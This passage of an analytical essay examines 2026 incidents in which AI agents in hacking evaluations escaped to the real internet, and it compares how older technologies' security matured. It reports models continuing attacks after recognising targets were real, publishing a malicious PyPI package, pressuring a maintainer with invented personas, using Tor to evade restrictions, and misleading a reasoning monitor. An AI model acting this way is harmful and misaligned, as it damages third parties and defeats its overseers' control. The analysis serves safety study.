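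They also agreed to leave out OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. The missed warnings it describes are believable, since they embarrass the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked whether there were others. Cotra has separately called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

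### An open connection nobody had checked

After OpenAI's news, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of those runs hit the same organisation, so there were three victims.

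All six runs took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that creates and helps run such tests for Anthropic. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had an open connection because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The models did not need to discover a hidden flaw to get out, and they broke into their victims' systems with basic methods such as trying weak passwords. Anthropic acknowledges that it or Irregular could have caught the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet beforehand or by watching the logs during the tests.

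The three models involved differed in how they behaved once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. It took passwords and other credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

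Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site programmers use to install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

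The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found that the machine had no connection to the exercise.

In July, Anthropic drew "cautious optimism" from this, because the newest of the three models had behaved best. It also called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, which are failures of the models' own values and judgment. Anthropic withdrew much of this in a later assessment. When its researchers reran the research model from various points in the incident, it usually went on attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck. They also edited Mythos 5's records to make it clearer that the internet was real, and its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, was much less likely to proceed when the researchers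 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now considers Mythos 5 the most worrying, and has dropped the suggestion that the models simply believed what they wrote about being in a simulation.

The later assessment also disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. Anthropic's July search had missed it, and staff found it in August while gathering records for METR. The total is now seven runs and four models, and the earliest case is three months older than the company first thought. Irregular had built that test too, so its tests had been leaving connections open since at least January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no other case as serious.

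In a similar accident, a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

### Internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave its models internet access, so they did not escape. It wanted them to be able to download tools so that it could measure the most they could do. AISI ran 122 attempts at two versions of a hacking exercise, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions that targeted real people or organisations or otherwise went beyond the test's intended limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

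In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented online personas to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but a human maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but concedes that in several cases this depended on human vigilance.

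The main limit on where the agents could go was a written instruction. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post summarizing the institute's technical report, notes that the prompt listed which networks the agents could attack but did not forbid them to manipulate people. In some runs, an error in the prompt also ruled out the intended way in, so the task seemed to have no legitimate solution. That error can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

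Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, so Mythos 5 went outside the limits in about 21% of its runs, compared with one in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's July review. The tests and models differed, but much of the gap is probably because all of AISI's runs had internet access from the start.

The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models. It says it was too slow to revisit that judgment as models improved, although it already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations. The outcome did not surprise Willison, because the institute had also turned off the filters that block hacking (Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*).

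The timing makes this case look worse, since the agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, in the week after OpenAI made the Hugging Face incident public. That left very little time to redesign a test, but enough to ask whether anybody was watching the ones in progress. AISI is also a government body with no product to sell, so the commercial incentives that Yudkowsky and Soares blame for careless containment cannot explain what happened, at least not directly. A simpler explanation is that the institute set its precautions for an earlier generation of models and was slow to update them.

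### How long each organisation took to notice

| Organisation | First known unauthorised activity outside | What led staff to act | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26 May, and again from 8 July | A security alert on 19 July | 54 days, or 11 from the second start |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April, for the earliest | OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | About three months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Gathering records for METR in August | About seven months |
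| AISI | 25 July | A security alert on 28 July | About three days |

The essay *Look at Them, Dancing* credited AISI with raising the alarm about 12 hours after its test had ended. But according to the institute, its staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, so some of the testing was still going on at the time of the alert. The 12 hours may refer to one run, but three days is a better measure of how long the misbehaviour lasted before anyone noticed.

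AISI was still far quicker than the others at three days, though it was partly lucky. Its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. If the agent had found a less conspicuous way around them, AISI might have taken much longer to notice.

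The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, which was impressive compared with OpenAI's response on 19 July. There, responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the company's cloud storage, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

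Hugging Face was also faster than OpenAI. It cut the agents off about two days after they first ran commands on its servers, and six days before the alert that made OpenAI stop. Its detection system uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security data. The attack happened on a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day. It is uncomfortable for the public that the victim noticed the attack before the company whose models carried it out. Most victims will be worse at detecting and stopping attacks than Hugging Face, as at least two victims of Anthropic's models were.

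Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes, but that all of them shared one failure, which was that "they weren't being monitored." This is true of Anthropic, where no one was reading the tests as they happened. Its runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a person watching would have had time to step in. The claim is also largely true of AISI, but less so of OpenAI, where monitoring was incomplete but worked more than once. The people at OpenAI who saw the results did not stop the tests or tell the colleagues who needed to know.

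### What routine good practice would have prevented

Anthropic's four incidents were almost entirely preventable. Trying to load a public website from inside the test machine would have revealed the open connection, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI could have limited its agents to the sites they needed for their tools, as it did in its other tests, and this would probably have blocked most of what they did. These cases support the view that the summer's events were ordinary bad security.

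Routine practice could also have cut OpenAI's incident short. The company could have required any test that reached the internet against orders to stop until someone could explain how. That rule would have halted the agents in late May, or on 27 June at the latest, without anyone having to foresee a flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run. It had also given many agents the same Artifactory login, which made the first message board easy to set up. When agents took over part of its research systems on 19 July, they used a recent but publicly known flaw in the operating system.

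Ordinary care would not have revealed the flaws in Artifactory, which its own maker had missed. After the July repair, the agents found another way out in less than two days. OpenAI had blocked only the latest attack, the same mistake elspood saw in web developers. Several independent barriers would have made escape harder, and OpenAI is now building them. But the agents found new flaws faster than the staff understood the old ones, and better models will presumably be faster still. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone won't be enough as agents become more capable.

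Good security would not have changed what the models were inclined to do. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of models "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind these incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is more worried. He told the magazine that companies have billions of dollars at stake in stopping models from taking unauthorised routes, and still can't. Anthropic's later tests give his view some support. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the newer models still need a very good sandbox.

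Monitoring, the remedy nearly everyone recommends, has a weakness here. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of its first three incidents. The monitors that can block a model's actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written arguments led the monitor to treat the internet as a simulation.

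## What became of earlier technologies that began insecure

AI companies have sold chatbots to the public for only about four years, which is too short to show whether their carelessness will last. The table therefore compares the security of eight older technologies at the start, about 10 years later and about 20 years later. The starting dates are approximate, and smartphones were more secure at the start than the rest.

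| Technology | At the start | About 10 years on | About 20 years on | What remained broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing computers, 1965 | Users could defeat the barriers between them | Air Force testers broke into Multics, one of the best systems (1974) | An improved Multics earned a high government rating (1985) | Most later systems left out its protections |
| Personal computers, 1981 | Any program could change anything | Much the same, and viruses spread on floppy disks | Windows XP shielded its core, but worms spread widely | Unpatched machines, and malware that users install themselves |
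| The web, 1991 | Pages and passwords travelled unencrypted | Shops and banks encrypted payments | Most pages still travelled unencrypted | Faulty websites and fake login pages |
| Wi-Fi encryption, 1997 | A method that researchers broke in 2001 | New devices had a sound method, but many networks used the old one | The sound method was normal, with one serious flaw that updates could fix | Old equipment and weak passwords |
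| Cloud storage, 2006 | Private unless a customer exposed it by mistake | Customers often exposed it by mistake | Amazon blocks public access to new storage by default | Older storage and other companies' products |
| Smartphones, 2007 | Mixed: isolated apps, but some programs with too much power | Encryption and app isolation were standard | Far fewer memory flaws on Android (after 19 years) | Commercial spyware, and phones that no longer get updates |
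| Connected devices, 1996 | Factory passwords and few updates | Much the same | The Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of devices | Much the same faults |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges, 2010 | Small firms kept customers' coins online | Large exchanges kept most coins offline | Not yet reached; the largest theft came in year 15 | Theft through staff and suppliers |

### Time-sharing and the personal computer

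Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once, so they needed protection from each other. In 1970 a US Defense Department task force chaired by Willis Ware of RAND reported that no existing system could keep secrets safe if people without security clearance could use it from unguarded terminals.

The Air Force wanted to let people with different clearances share a computer at the Pentagon, and it offered to pay Honeywell to improve the security of its Multics operating system. Honeywell declined at first because it thought Multics was secure enough. Karger and Schell, then young Air Force officers, set out to prove Honeywell wrong, as they recount in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). They broke in and planted a hidden entrance, or trap door, in the developers' working copy of Multics. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon with the rest of the system. Their 1974 report hinted at the trap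 door, but nobody found it for about another year.

Even so, the report judged Multics significantly better than its rivals, and good enough for a closed group in which everyone had at least a Secret clearance. Honeywell made improvements, and in 1985 Multics earned a B2 rating under the Orange Book, the US government's standard for secure computers. A deeper redesign ended when the Air Force ordered its computer security work to stop in August 1976. Karger and Schell, who are not neutral because they had recommended the redesign, say the work was cheap, successful and popular with the other services.

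A section of their 2002 paper is headed "Security has gotten worse, not better". They argue that developers of smaller computers wrongly decided that a machine with one user needed little protection, before the internet connected those machines to strangers. The industry also lost specific protections. Multics had almost no buffer overflows, the memory errors that elspood saw disappear from web applications. Its programmers used PL/I, a language that required them to state the maximum length of every piece of text, and its hardware blocked data from running as a program. Personal computer software mostly used C, which has no such requirement. Windows did not give ordinary users a comparable block on running data until 2004, three decades after the Multics report.

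Earl Boebert, another Multics veteran, agreed. In a conference speech that Shapiro reports in *extracting the lessons of Multics*, Boebert complained of how little anyone had learned from the project in 40 years.

Multics is a harsh standard for personal computers, because it ran on expensive machines with professional administrators. Karger and Schell also allowed for kinder explanations, such as less capable attackers or less valuable information. They called it "unthinkable" that another thirty years would pass without either horrific disasters or the arrival of effective security in ordinary products. After 24 of those years, the result is somewhere in between. Ordinary computers now isolate programs and update themselves, partly because of a reform that Microsoft began in 2002, but criminals still regularly break into them.

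### Known remedies that took years to spread

Wi-Fi had the fastest repair of the eight. Its first encryption method, WEP, dates from 1997. In 2001 researchers showed how an eavesdropper could work out a network's key. The industry finished a sound replacement, WPA2, in 2004, and from 2006, nine years after WEP appeared, new devices had to support it to be certified.

But people keep routers and cash registers for a long time, and new standards don't change the installed base, the equipment and software already in use. The thieves who robbed the retailer TJX got in through a store's Wi-Fi in 2005, when the company still used WEP. By 2007 researchers could break WEP in under a minute.

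The web also had a remedy early but took much longer to adopt it. Netscape released encryption for web pages in 1995, but about two decades passed before most pages used it. Site owners had to buy and install a certificate, and most saw no reason to unless they were taking payments. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that began giving certificates away in late 2015, reported that the encrypted share of page loads rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020.

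Amazon's cloud storage was private from the start, but customers could easily make it public by accident. In 2017 a contractor for the Republican Party left data on about 198 million American voters open to anyone. In 2018 Amazon added a setting that blocks public access, and in April 2023 it turned the setting on for all new storage. These changes made accidental exposure harder, though customers probably did not become more careful.

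Anthropic's website leak in 2026 looks worse because its publishing tool still made files public by default, three years after Amazon had finished switching to private defaults. The lesson was well known by then, but the people who set up the website had not learned it.

In all three technologies, engineers had a good fix years before most people used it, and it spread once it was free, automatic or compulsory. Early carelessness was therefore a poor guide to whether the problem would end, though a better one to how long people would tolerate it when fixing it took effort.

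### Whether flaws run out

A product might also become safer just because people keep finding and fixing its flaws, but only if the flaws start to run out. A version of a program is released with a fixed stock of flaws. If repairs remove these and introduce few new ones, reports about that version should become rarer as it ages. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this decline in a public database of vulnerabilities as it stood in May 2003.

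Rescorla tracked Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 and found no clear decline in the rate at which flaws were discovered in any of them. Combining 1,391 flaws from many programs did show a decline, with half of the remaining flaws found about every 2.5 years. But this estimate is a best case, because recent programs had not existed long enough to have old flaws, which made old flaws look rarer than they were. Rescorla concluded that the evidence that flaws were running out was very weak, and that the true rate of depletion might be zero.

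*Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, has better data on when flaws were introduced. They searched the code history of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first, to find when each flaw entered. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in the 7.5 years after May 1998, 87, or 62%, were already in the version from that month, where the study begins. That original code still made up 61% of the system at the end of the study, so its share of the vulnerabilities was roughly proportional to its size.

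Half of the old flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to surface. But reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and a statistical model suggested that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Even in OpenBSD, the decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Rescorla had about three years of data on FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0, probably too little to detect such a slow change. The short time span does not explain the results for Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, which had been on sale for almost seven years. Most likely, flaws slowly run out in software whose developers work hard to remove them, and in other software the decline may be too slow to notice.

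A later, longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and the web browser Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Both had fewer known flaws per line of code over time, but new code was not reliably safer than new code had been years before. The products improved because people cleaned up old code, while programmers kept making much the same mistakes, especially in handling memory.

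Ordinary business software may not improve at all. BetaNews' *Apps gain more security flaws as they get older* reports that Veracode, which sells security testing, found flaws in 32% of applications at their first scan and in nearly 70% of those in use for five years. The measure is crude, since an application with a single flaw counts as flawed, and applications tend to grow. Still, most companies' software probably gets less care than OpenBSD.

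All of these studies count the flaws that people found, not all the flaws that exist. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) analysed a decade of vulnerabilities and concluded that the speed of discovery depends much more on circumstances outside the software than on its quality. For example, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that in 2026 one Firefox release fixed 22 flaws found with an Anthropic model, and a release soon afterwards fixed 271 found with a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview. The count rose because the search had improved, not because Firefox had suddenly become worse.

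Anthropic reported that many of the flaws its model found were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, unreported, for 27 years, including most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, thinks AI changes the answer to Rescorla's question. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, he calls the defects "finite" and says that defenders can "finally find them all". That could be true of Firefox if AI finds flaws faster than programmers add them, but somebody also has to fix them. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, points out that almost none of the flaws found in Anthropic's wider project had been patched when the company published a status report, and complains that the company withheld the details. Unlike Firefox, much of the world's software has neither paid staff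 nor automatic updates.

### Smartphones, where the lessons carried over

Smartphone makers had seen how insecure personal computers had been. Android gave each app its own user account so that apps could not read each other's files, much as time-sharing systems had separated people. Apple reviewed every app before users could install it. These lessons were not fully applied at first. The first iPhone, in 2007, ran its main programs with full control over the device, and researchers broke into it within weeks. Apple soon restricted those programs. By 2019, a company that bought hacking methods was offering up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. That price suggests that such attacks had become difficult, though governments could still buy spyware that carried them out.

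Memory-safety flaws, such as buffer overflows, had been the largest source of Android's vulnerabilities since its first release, according to the Android Open Source Project. Around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in languages that prevent most of these errors, such as Rust, and left most of the old code in place. Google (2024) reported that these flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time.

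It may seem odd that leaving the old code alone could work. Google explains it by assuming that flaws decay exponentially:

$$\frac{\text{flaws left after } t \text{ years}}{\text{flaws at the start}} = e^{-t/\lambda}$$

Here λ is the average time a flaw survives. If it is 2.5 years, as in Google's simulation, five-year-old code still has about one in seven (e⁻²) of its original flaws. Most of the danger is therefore in new code, and a team that stops adding flaws can let the old ones dwindle as people find and fix them. Rescorla's results cast doubt on whether flaws decay like this at all, and Ozment and Schechter could not fit an exponential curve to the OpenBSD data. Google's own products, though, seem to have roughly followed the formula.

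The share of memory-safety flaws in Android fell mainly because there were fewer of them, not because other flaws became more common. Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019 and, in a later post, projected 36 for the whole of 2024. Android still has many flaws, however. Arghire (2026) reports in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that a single monthly update fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities of all kinds. One of them let an attacker run code on a phone without the owner doing anything. Better searching may explain much of that total, as it did for Firefox.

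Vander Stoep makes a much bolder comparison, estimating 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust against about 1,000 in Android's older languages. The first number rests on one flaw in fairly young code, which Google caught before release. The second is far higher than the 6.6 reported vulnerabilities of every kind per million lines that Ozment and Schechter counted in OpenBSD, though they and Vander Stoep surely counted different things. Rust is probably much safer, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

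The effort of switching to Rust may matter more than the ratio. Google's reviewers spent about 25% less time on changes written in Rust, and its engineers had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often. Once the team had learned the language, the safer choice also took less work. Multics had already avoided buffer overflows through its choice of language half a century earlier.

### Connected devices and exchanges, where they did not

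Many internet-connected cameras and home routers run Linux, the same core software as Android. Their makers could have adopted the same protections, but many didn't even secure the passwords. In 2016 the Mirai malware tried about 60 combinations of factory-set usernames and passwords, and at its peak it controlled around 600,000 devices. Its operators used them to flood websites with traffic, and one attack, on the journalist Brian Krebs's site, reached about 620 gigabits per second. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare measured an attack nearly 50 times as large, at 29.7 terabits per second, from a descendant of Mirai called Aisuru. Faster home connections account for some of the growth, but after nine years attackers could still take over huge numbers of badly secured devices.

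A few large companies control the software on nearly all phones and can send out fixes. Cheap internet-connected cameras come from hundreds of firms, many of which stop supporting a model soon after selling it. Owners may never notice that a camera has been hacked, because it still works normally while attackers use it against someone else. Some governments have started to ban factory-set passwords, but the devices already sold will remain in use for years.

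Cryptocurrency exchanges are a harder case to explain, because an exchange that loses its customers' money usually suffers at once. The researchers Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin found in 2013 that 18 of 40 bitcoin exchanges had already closed. Mt. Gox, the largest early exchange, collapsed in 2014 after losing about 850,000 bitcoins, of which it later found 200,000. The surviving exchanges learned to keep most of their coins offline. Even so, in February 2025 hackers working for North Korea tampered with a supplier's software and stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

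Bybit borrowed enough to cover the loss and stayed open, so its customers did much better than those of Mt. Gox. Exchanges have become better at surviving a theft, but they still can't reliably prevent one. Bybit had a strong motive to protect its assets, but that was not enough to keep out an attacker as determined as North Korea. AI companies have a similar motive to protect their model weights, and they may face some of the same thieves.

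### Microsoft's relapse

An organisation can also lose good security after achieving it. Microsoft's 2002 security reform made it an example to the rest of the industry. But in 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major incidents, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul".

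The board found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it long before the attack. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after that process caused a major outage in 2021. It did not know how the hackers had got the key, and it did not detect the intrusion itself. One of its customers, the US State Department, detected it, much as Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents before OpenAI realised what they had done.

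Microsoft had already announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. In May 2024, after the board's report, it expanded the programme and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of any conflicting priority. By September 2024 Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time on security. It also said it had moved its most important keys into special hardware and automated their replacement, the routine that had failed.

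Most of this is Microsoft's own description of its efforts, and the number of engineers doesn't measure results. In July 2025, after those efforts began, Microsoft released a patch for SharePoint, its document-sharing software, that did not fully fix the vulnerability. Attackers got around it and broke into hundreds of organisations. One faulty patch cannot show that the new programme failed, and SharePoint's code is old. But it is a bad sign, because it is the kind of partial repair that elspood complained about and Microsoft had been working on the problem for over twenty years.

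Microsoft's security improved greatly after 2002 but later relapsed, so its history does not fully support either the view that careless AI companies will stay careless or the view that they will learn. A reasonable explanation is that good security depends on continual effort, which managers can reduce when the danger seems remote or something else seems more urgent.

### The base rate

Five of the eight technologies eventually improved in a lasting way: personal computers, the web, Wi-Fi, cloud storage and smartphones. The main original fault of each is no longer normal in new products. Among the other three, time-sharing improved, but the industry then discarded much of what it had learned. Connected devices have improved little, and exchanges still lose enormous sums.

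All eight began with serious weaknesses, so the 38% already accounts for a careless start and can replace the invented 53% in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. If the same kind of failure recurs after a shock, and such repeats are three times as common among technologies that never mature as among those that do, the probability of never maturing rises to about 64%. If repeats are nearly as common among those that do mature, as elspood's experience suggests, it rises only to about 43%.

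Improvement was usually slow. New Wi-Fi equipment had sound security after about nine years, and smartphones after roughly ten. Cloud storage took 17 years to get its safer default, personal computers took more than 20 and the web took about 26. Only two of the eight technologies had their main fault fixed within about ten years. It can therefore be true both that technologies usually become safer and that they usually stay unsafe for a decade or more.

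With only eight cases, the true rate of eventual improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, even if they were a random sample. The sample is also biased towards technologies that people managed to make tolerable, because it includes only those that became important enough to remember. A list of technologies still in wide use leaves out failures such as Adobe's Flash, which once ran most of the web's animations and games but had serious security holes for years, until browser makers dropped it and Adobe ended support in 2020. The selection problem is worse for OpenBSD, which Ozment and Schechter chose for its developers' unusual attention to security.

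The count also depends on which fault each technology is judged by. The web got much better at encrypting pages, but improved much less at keeping criminals from tricking people into giving up their passwords. If the web were judged by the second problem, it would be a failure, and the score would be four out of eight. The cases are also not independent, because the same few companies produced several of the improvements and phone makers learned from computer makers.

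Most of these biases make improvement look more common than it was, so 63% is probably too high. A fairer estimate is about an even chance of lasting improvement after a careless start, and perhaps a one-in-five chance of it within ten years.

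## Which shocks changed security practice

Several technologies became safer after an incident frightened or embarrassed someone with the power to act. Other incidents were just as alarming but changed almost nothing. Optimists about AI companies think they will learn from their failures of 2026, so it helps to know why only some shocks lead to improvements.

### From an incident to a lasting change

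Before an incident changes security practice, someone has to notice it, and people have to blame it on a cause they could remove. A person with authority has to take up the problem and then find money for it. Engineers then have to build a remedy, and the remedy has to reach the computers that need it.

The process can fail at any of these points. Anthropic learned nothing from its break-in of January 2026 for seven months, because nobody had noticed it. People can blame the attacker and leave the flaw unfixed. A security team can know what to do but lack the authority to make other teams do it. A fix can also be available but go unused. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, spread around the world in minutes through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, even though Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier.

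A simple calculation shows how often a process like this could fail. Suppose that each of the six steps (noticing, blaming, taking up, funding, building and deploying) has an 80% chance of succeeding:

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

Only about a quarter of incidents would then lead to lasting change, even though each step usually works. The 80% figure is invented, and the steps are not independent, because a determined chief executive makes funding, building and deployment all more likely. This is one reason authority matters so much in the cases below.

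### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that overloaded computers across the early internet. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, helped work out how to stop it. His paper *A Failure to Learn from the Past* gives estimates of 3,000 to 6,000 infected machines, or 5% to 10% of the network.

The worm exploited three weaknesses. One common program had a buffer overflow. A mail program often came with a debugging feature switched on that let strangers run commands. Many machines also let in users from other machines without a password.

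Programmers at Berkeley published a partial fix for the worm in less than 12 hours, and most machines were back online by 8 November. That day about 50 people met officials of the National Computer Security Center. They concluded that an informal network of experts who knew each other had stopped the worm, and they recommended a permanent crisis centre.

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University only after someone broke into a computer on the military's part of the network on 29 November 1988. Spafford attributes the decision to the break-in coming so soon after the Morris worm. The delay was only three weeks, though, so DARPA might have acted even without the break-in.

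Setting up the centre was easy because one agency could pay for it and no company had to change a product. The software hardly improved. In 2003 Spafford found all three weaknesses still common and traced more than a quarter of reported flaws to buffer overflows. The standard for the C programming language, approved a year after the worm, kept the function that had caused the overflow, and the committee did not remove it until 2011. Makers of Unix, the operating system that the worm attacked, did adopt one remedy. They hid the file of scrambled passwords that the worm had used to guess people's logins.

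Much of the argument afterwards was about Morris. Some people wanted him in prison, while others wanted to reward him and punish the vendors and operators for being sloppy. A court gave him three years' probation, community service and a fine of $10,050. None of this fixed any software, and nobody could have ordered a general repair, because many companies sold their own versions of Unix and thousands of administrators ran them.

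Spafford complained again in CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023) that organisations were still producing software in C and C++, the languages most prone to buffer overflows. He argued that universities teach these languages because their graduates might not find jobs otherwise. He was a little too pessimistic, since memory flaws on Android had fallen a long way by then, but that improvement began three decades after the worm.

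### Code Red, Nimda and the Gates memo

In July 2001, the Code Red worm broke into hundreds of thousands of computers running IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Nimda, which attacked IIS among other things, followed in September. Microsoft had released a patch for the hole Code Red used a month before the worm appeared, but the research firm Gartner still blamed IIS. It told businesses hit by both worms to "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS" and named two competitors, The Register (2001) reported. Within about two weeks, Microsoft's Windows division was reviewing its security work and holding conference calls with important customers, according to *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001).

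Microsoft already employed people who knew what needed fixing, including Christopher Budd, who joined its Security Response Center in April 2001. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo*, he recalls that the centre belonged to the marketing organisation for Windows Server, the only group that saw the point of fixing reported flaws. Other teams resisted so often that the centre's staff kept a list of the usual excuses, such as "It's just a theoretical issue". Microsoft had announced two security initiatives during 2001, but according to eWeek's *Gates*, it had always gone back to putting ease of use first.

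In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard, one of the company's security engineers, describes what changed. In October 2001 the team building .NET, a new platform for programmers, stopped work to hunt for security flaws. In December Howard spent two hours explaining such flaws to Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, and gave him a book Howard had co-written on secure programming. The following Monday, Gates wrote that he had read it.

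In January 2002 Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo telling them to choose security when it conflicted with new features. His reason was commercial, since he wrote that without security people would not be willing or able to use the rest of the company's work (quoted in eWeek's *Microsofts About-Face*). Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the memo as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year and thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the head of the company. Budd says the memo ended the resistance from other teams.

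Redmondmag's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002) reported that Microsoft planned to stop work on new operating systems for February and train 7,000 programmers. By July, Gates was telling customers that 8,500 engineers had taken part and that the effort had cost more than $100 million, mostly in developers' time (Fisher, 2002, *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*). Microsoft later said that the effort had involved more than 11,000 engineers and taken ten weeks. These figures may count different groups of people, but even the smallest represents a very large interruption for a software company.

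*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) explains how Microsoft turned a single pause into a routine. Designers list the ways an attacker could misuse a new product, automated tools scan the code, and a separate security team reviews the product before release. By 2005 Microsoft was requiring this process for nearly all software that handled personal data or connected to a network, along with yearly training for the engineers.

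Microsoft measured the results by counting its security bulletins, the notices it publishes when it fixes flaws. Microsoft compared equal periods for three products:

| Product | Without the new process | With it | Length of each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server systems (serious bulletins only) | 40, for Windows 2000 | 9, for Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on sale |
| SQL Server 2000, a database | 13 | 3 | 15 months |
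| Exchange 2000, an email server | 7 | 1 | 21 months |

The falls in bulletins are unlikely to be luck. If bulletins arrived independently and nothing had changed, a fall as steep as SQL Server's would happen about 1% of the time, and one as steep as Exchange's about 4%. The age of the software doesn't easily explain the falls either, since Rescorla found no clear tendency for flaws to run out as products aged.

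Still, Microsoft was assessing its own work. One bulletin can cover several flaws, and MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) describes one that covered four. Windows Server 2003 probably also had fewer users in its first year, which gave attackers less reason to study it. Critics complained that Microsoft had rated the two Windows versions on different scales, and Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) replied that the company had re-rated the older bulletins by the newer rules. Lipner and Howard, who helped run the programme, called it "premature" to draw firm conclusions. Security probably did improve, but by somewhat less than the 78% fall in Windows bulletins.

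Customers did not feel much safer at first. Slammer came 12 months after the memo and the Blaster worm 19 months after it, and Budd recalls that both did more damage than the worms of 2001. Blaster exploited a flaw present even in Windows Server 2003, the first system to go through the new process. Anyone applying the earlier Bayesian example to Microsoft in August 2003 would have seen serious failures recur after a shock and given up on the company just as it was improving. Microsoft's experience therefore supports elspood's view of repeats.

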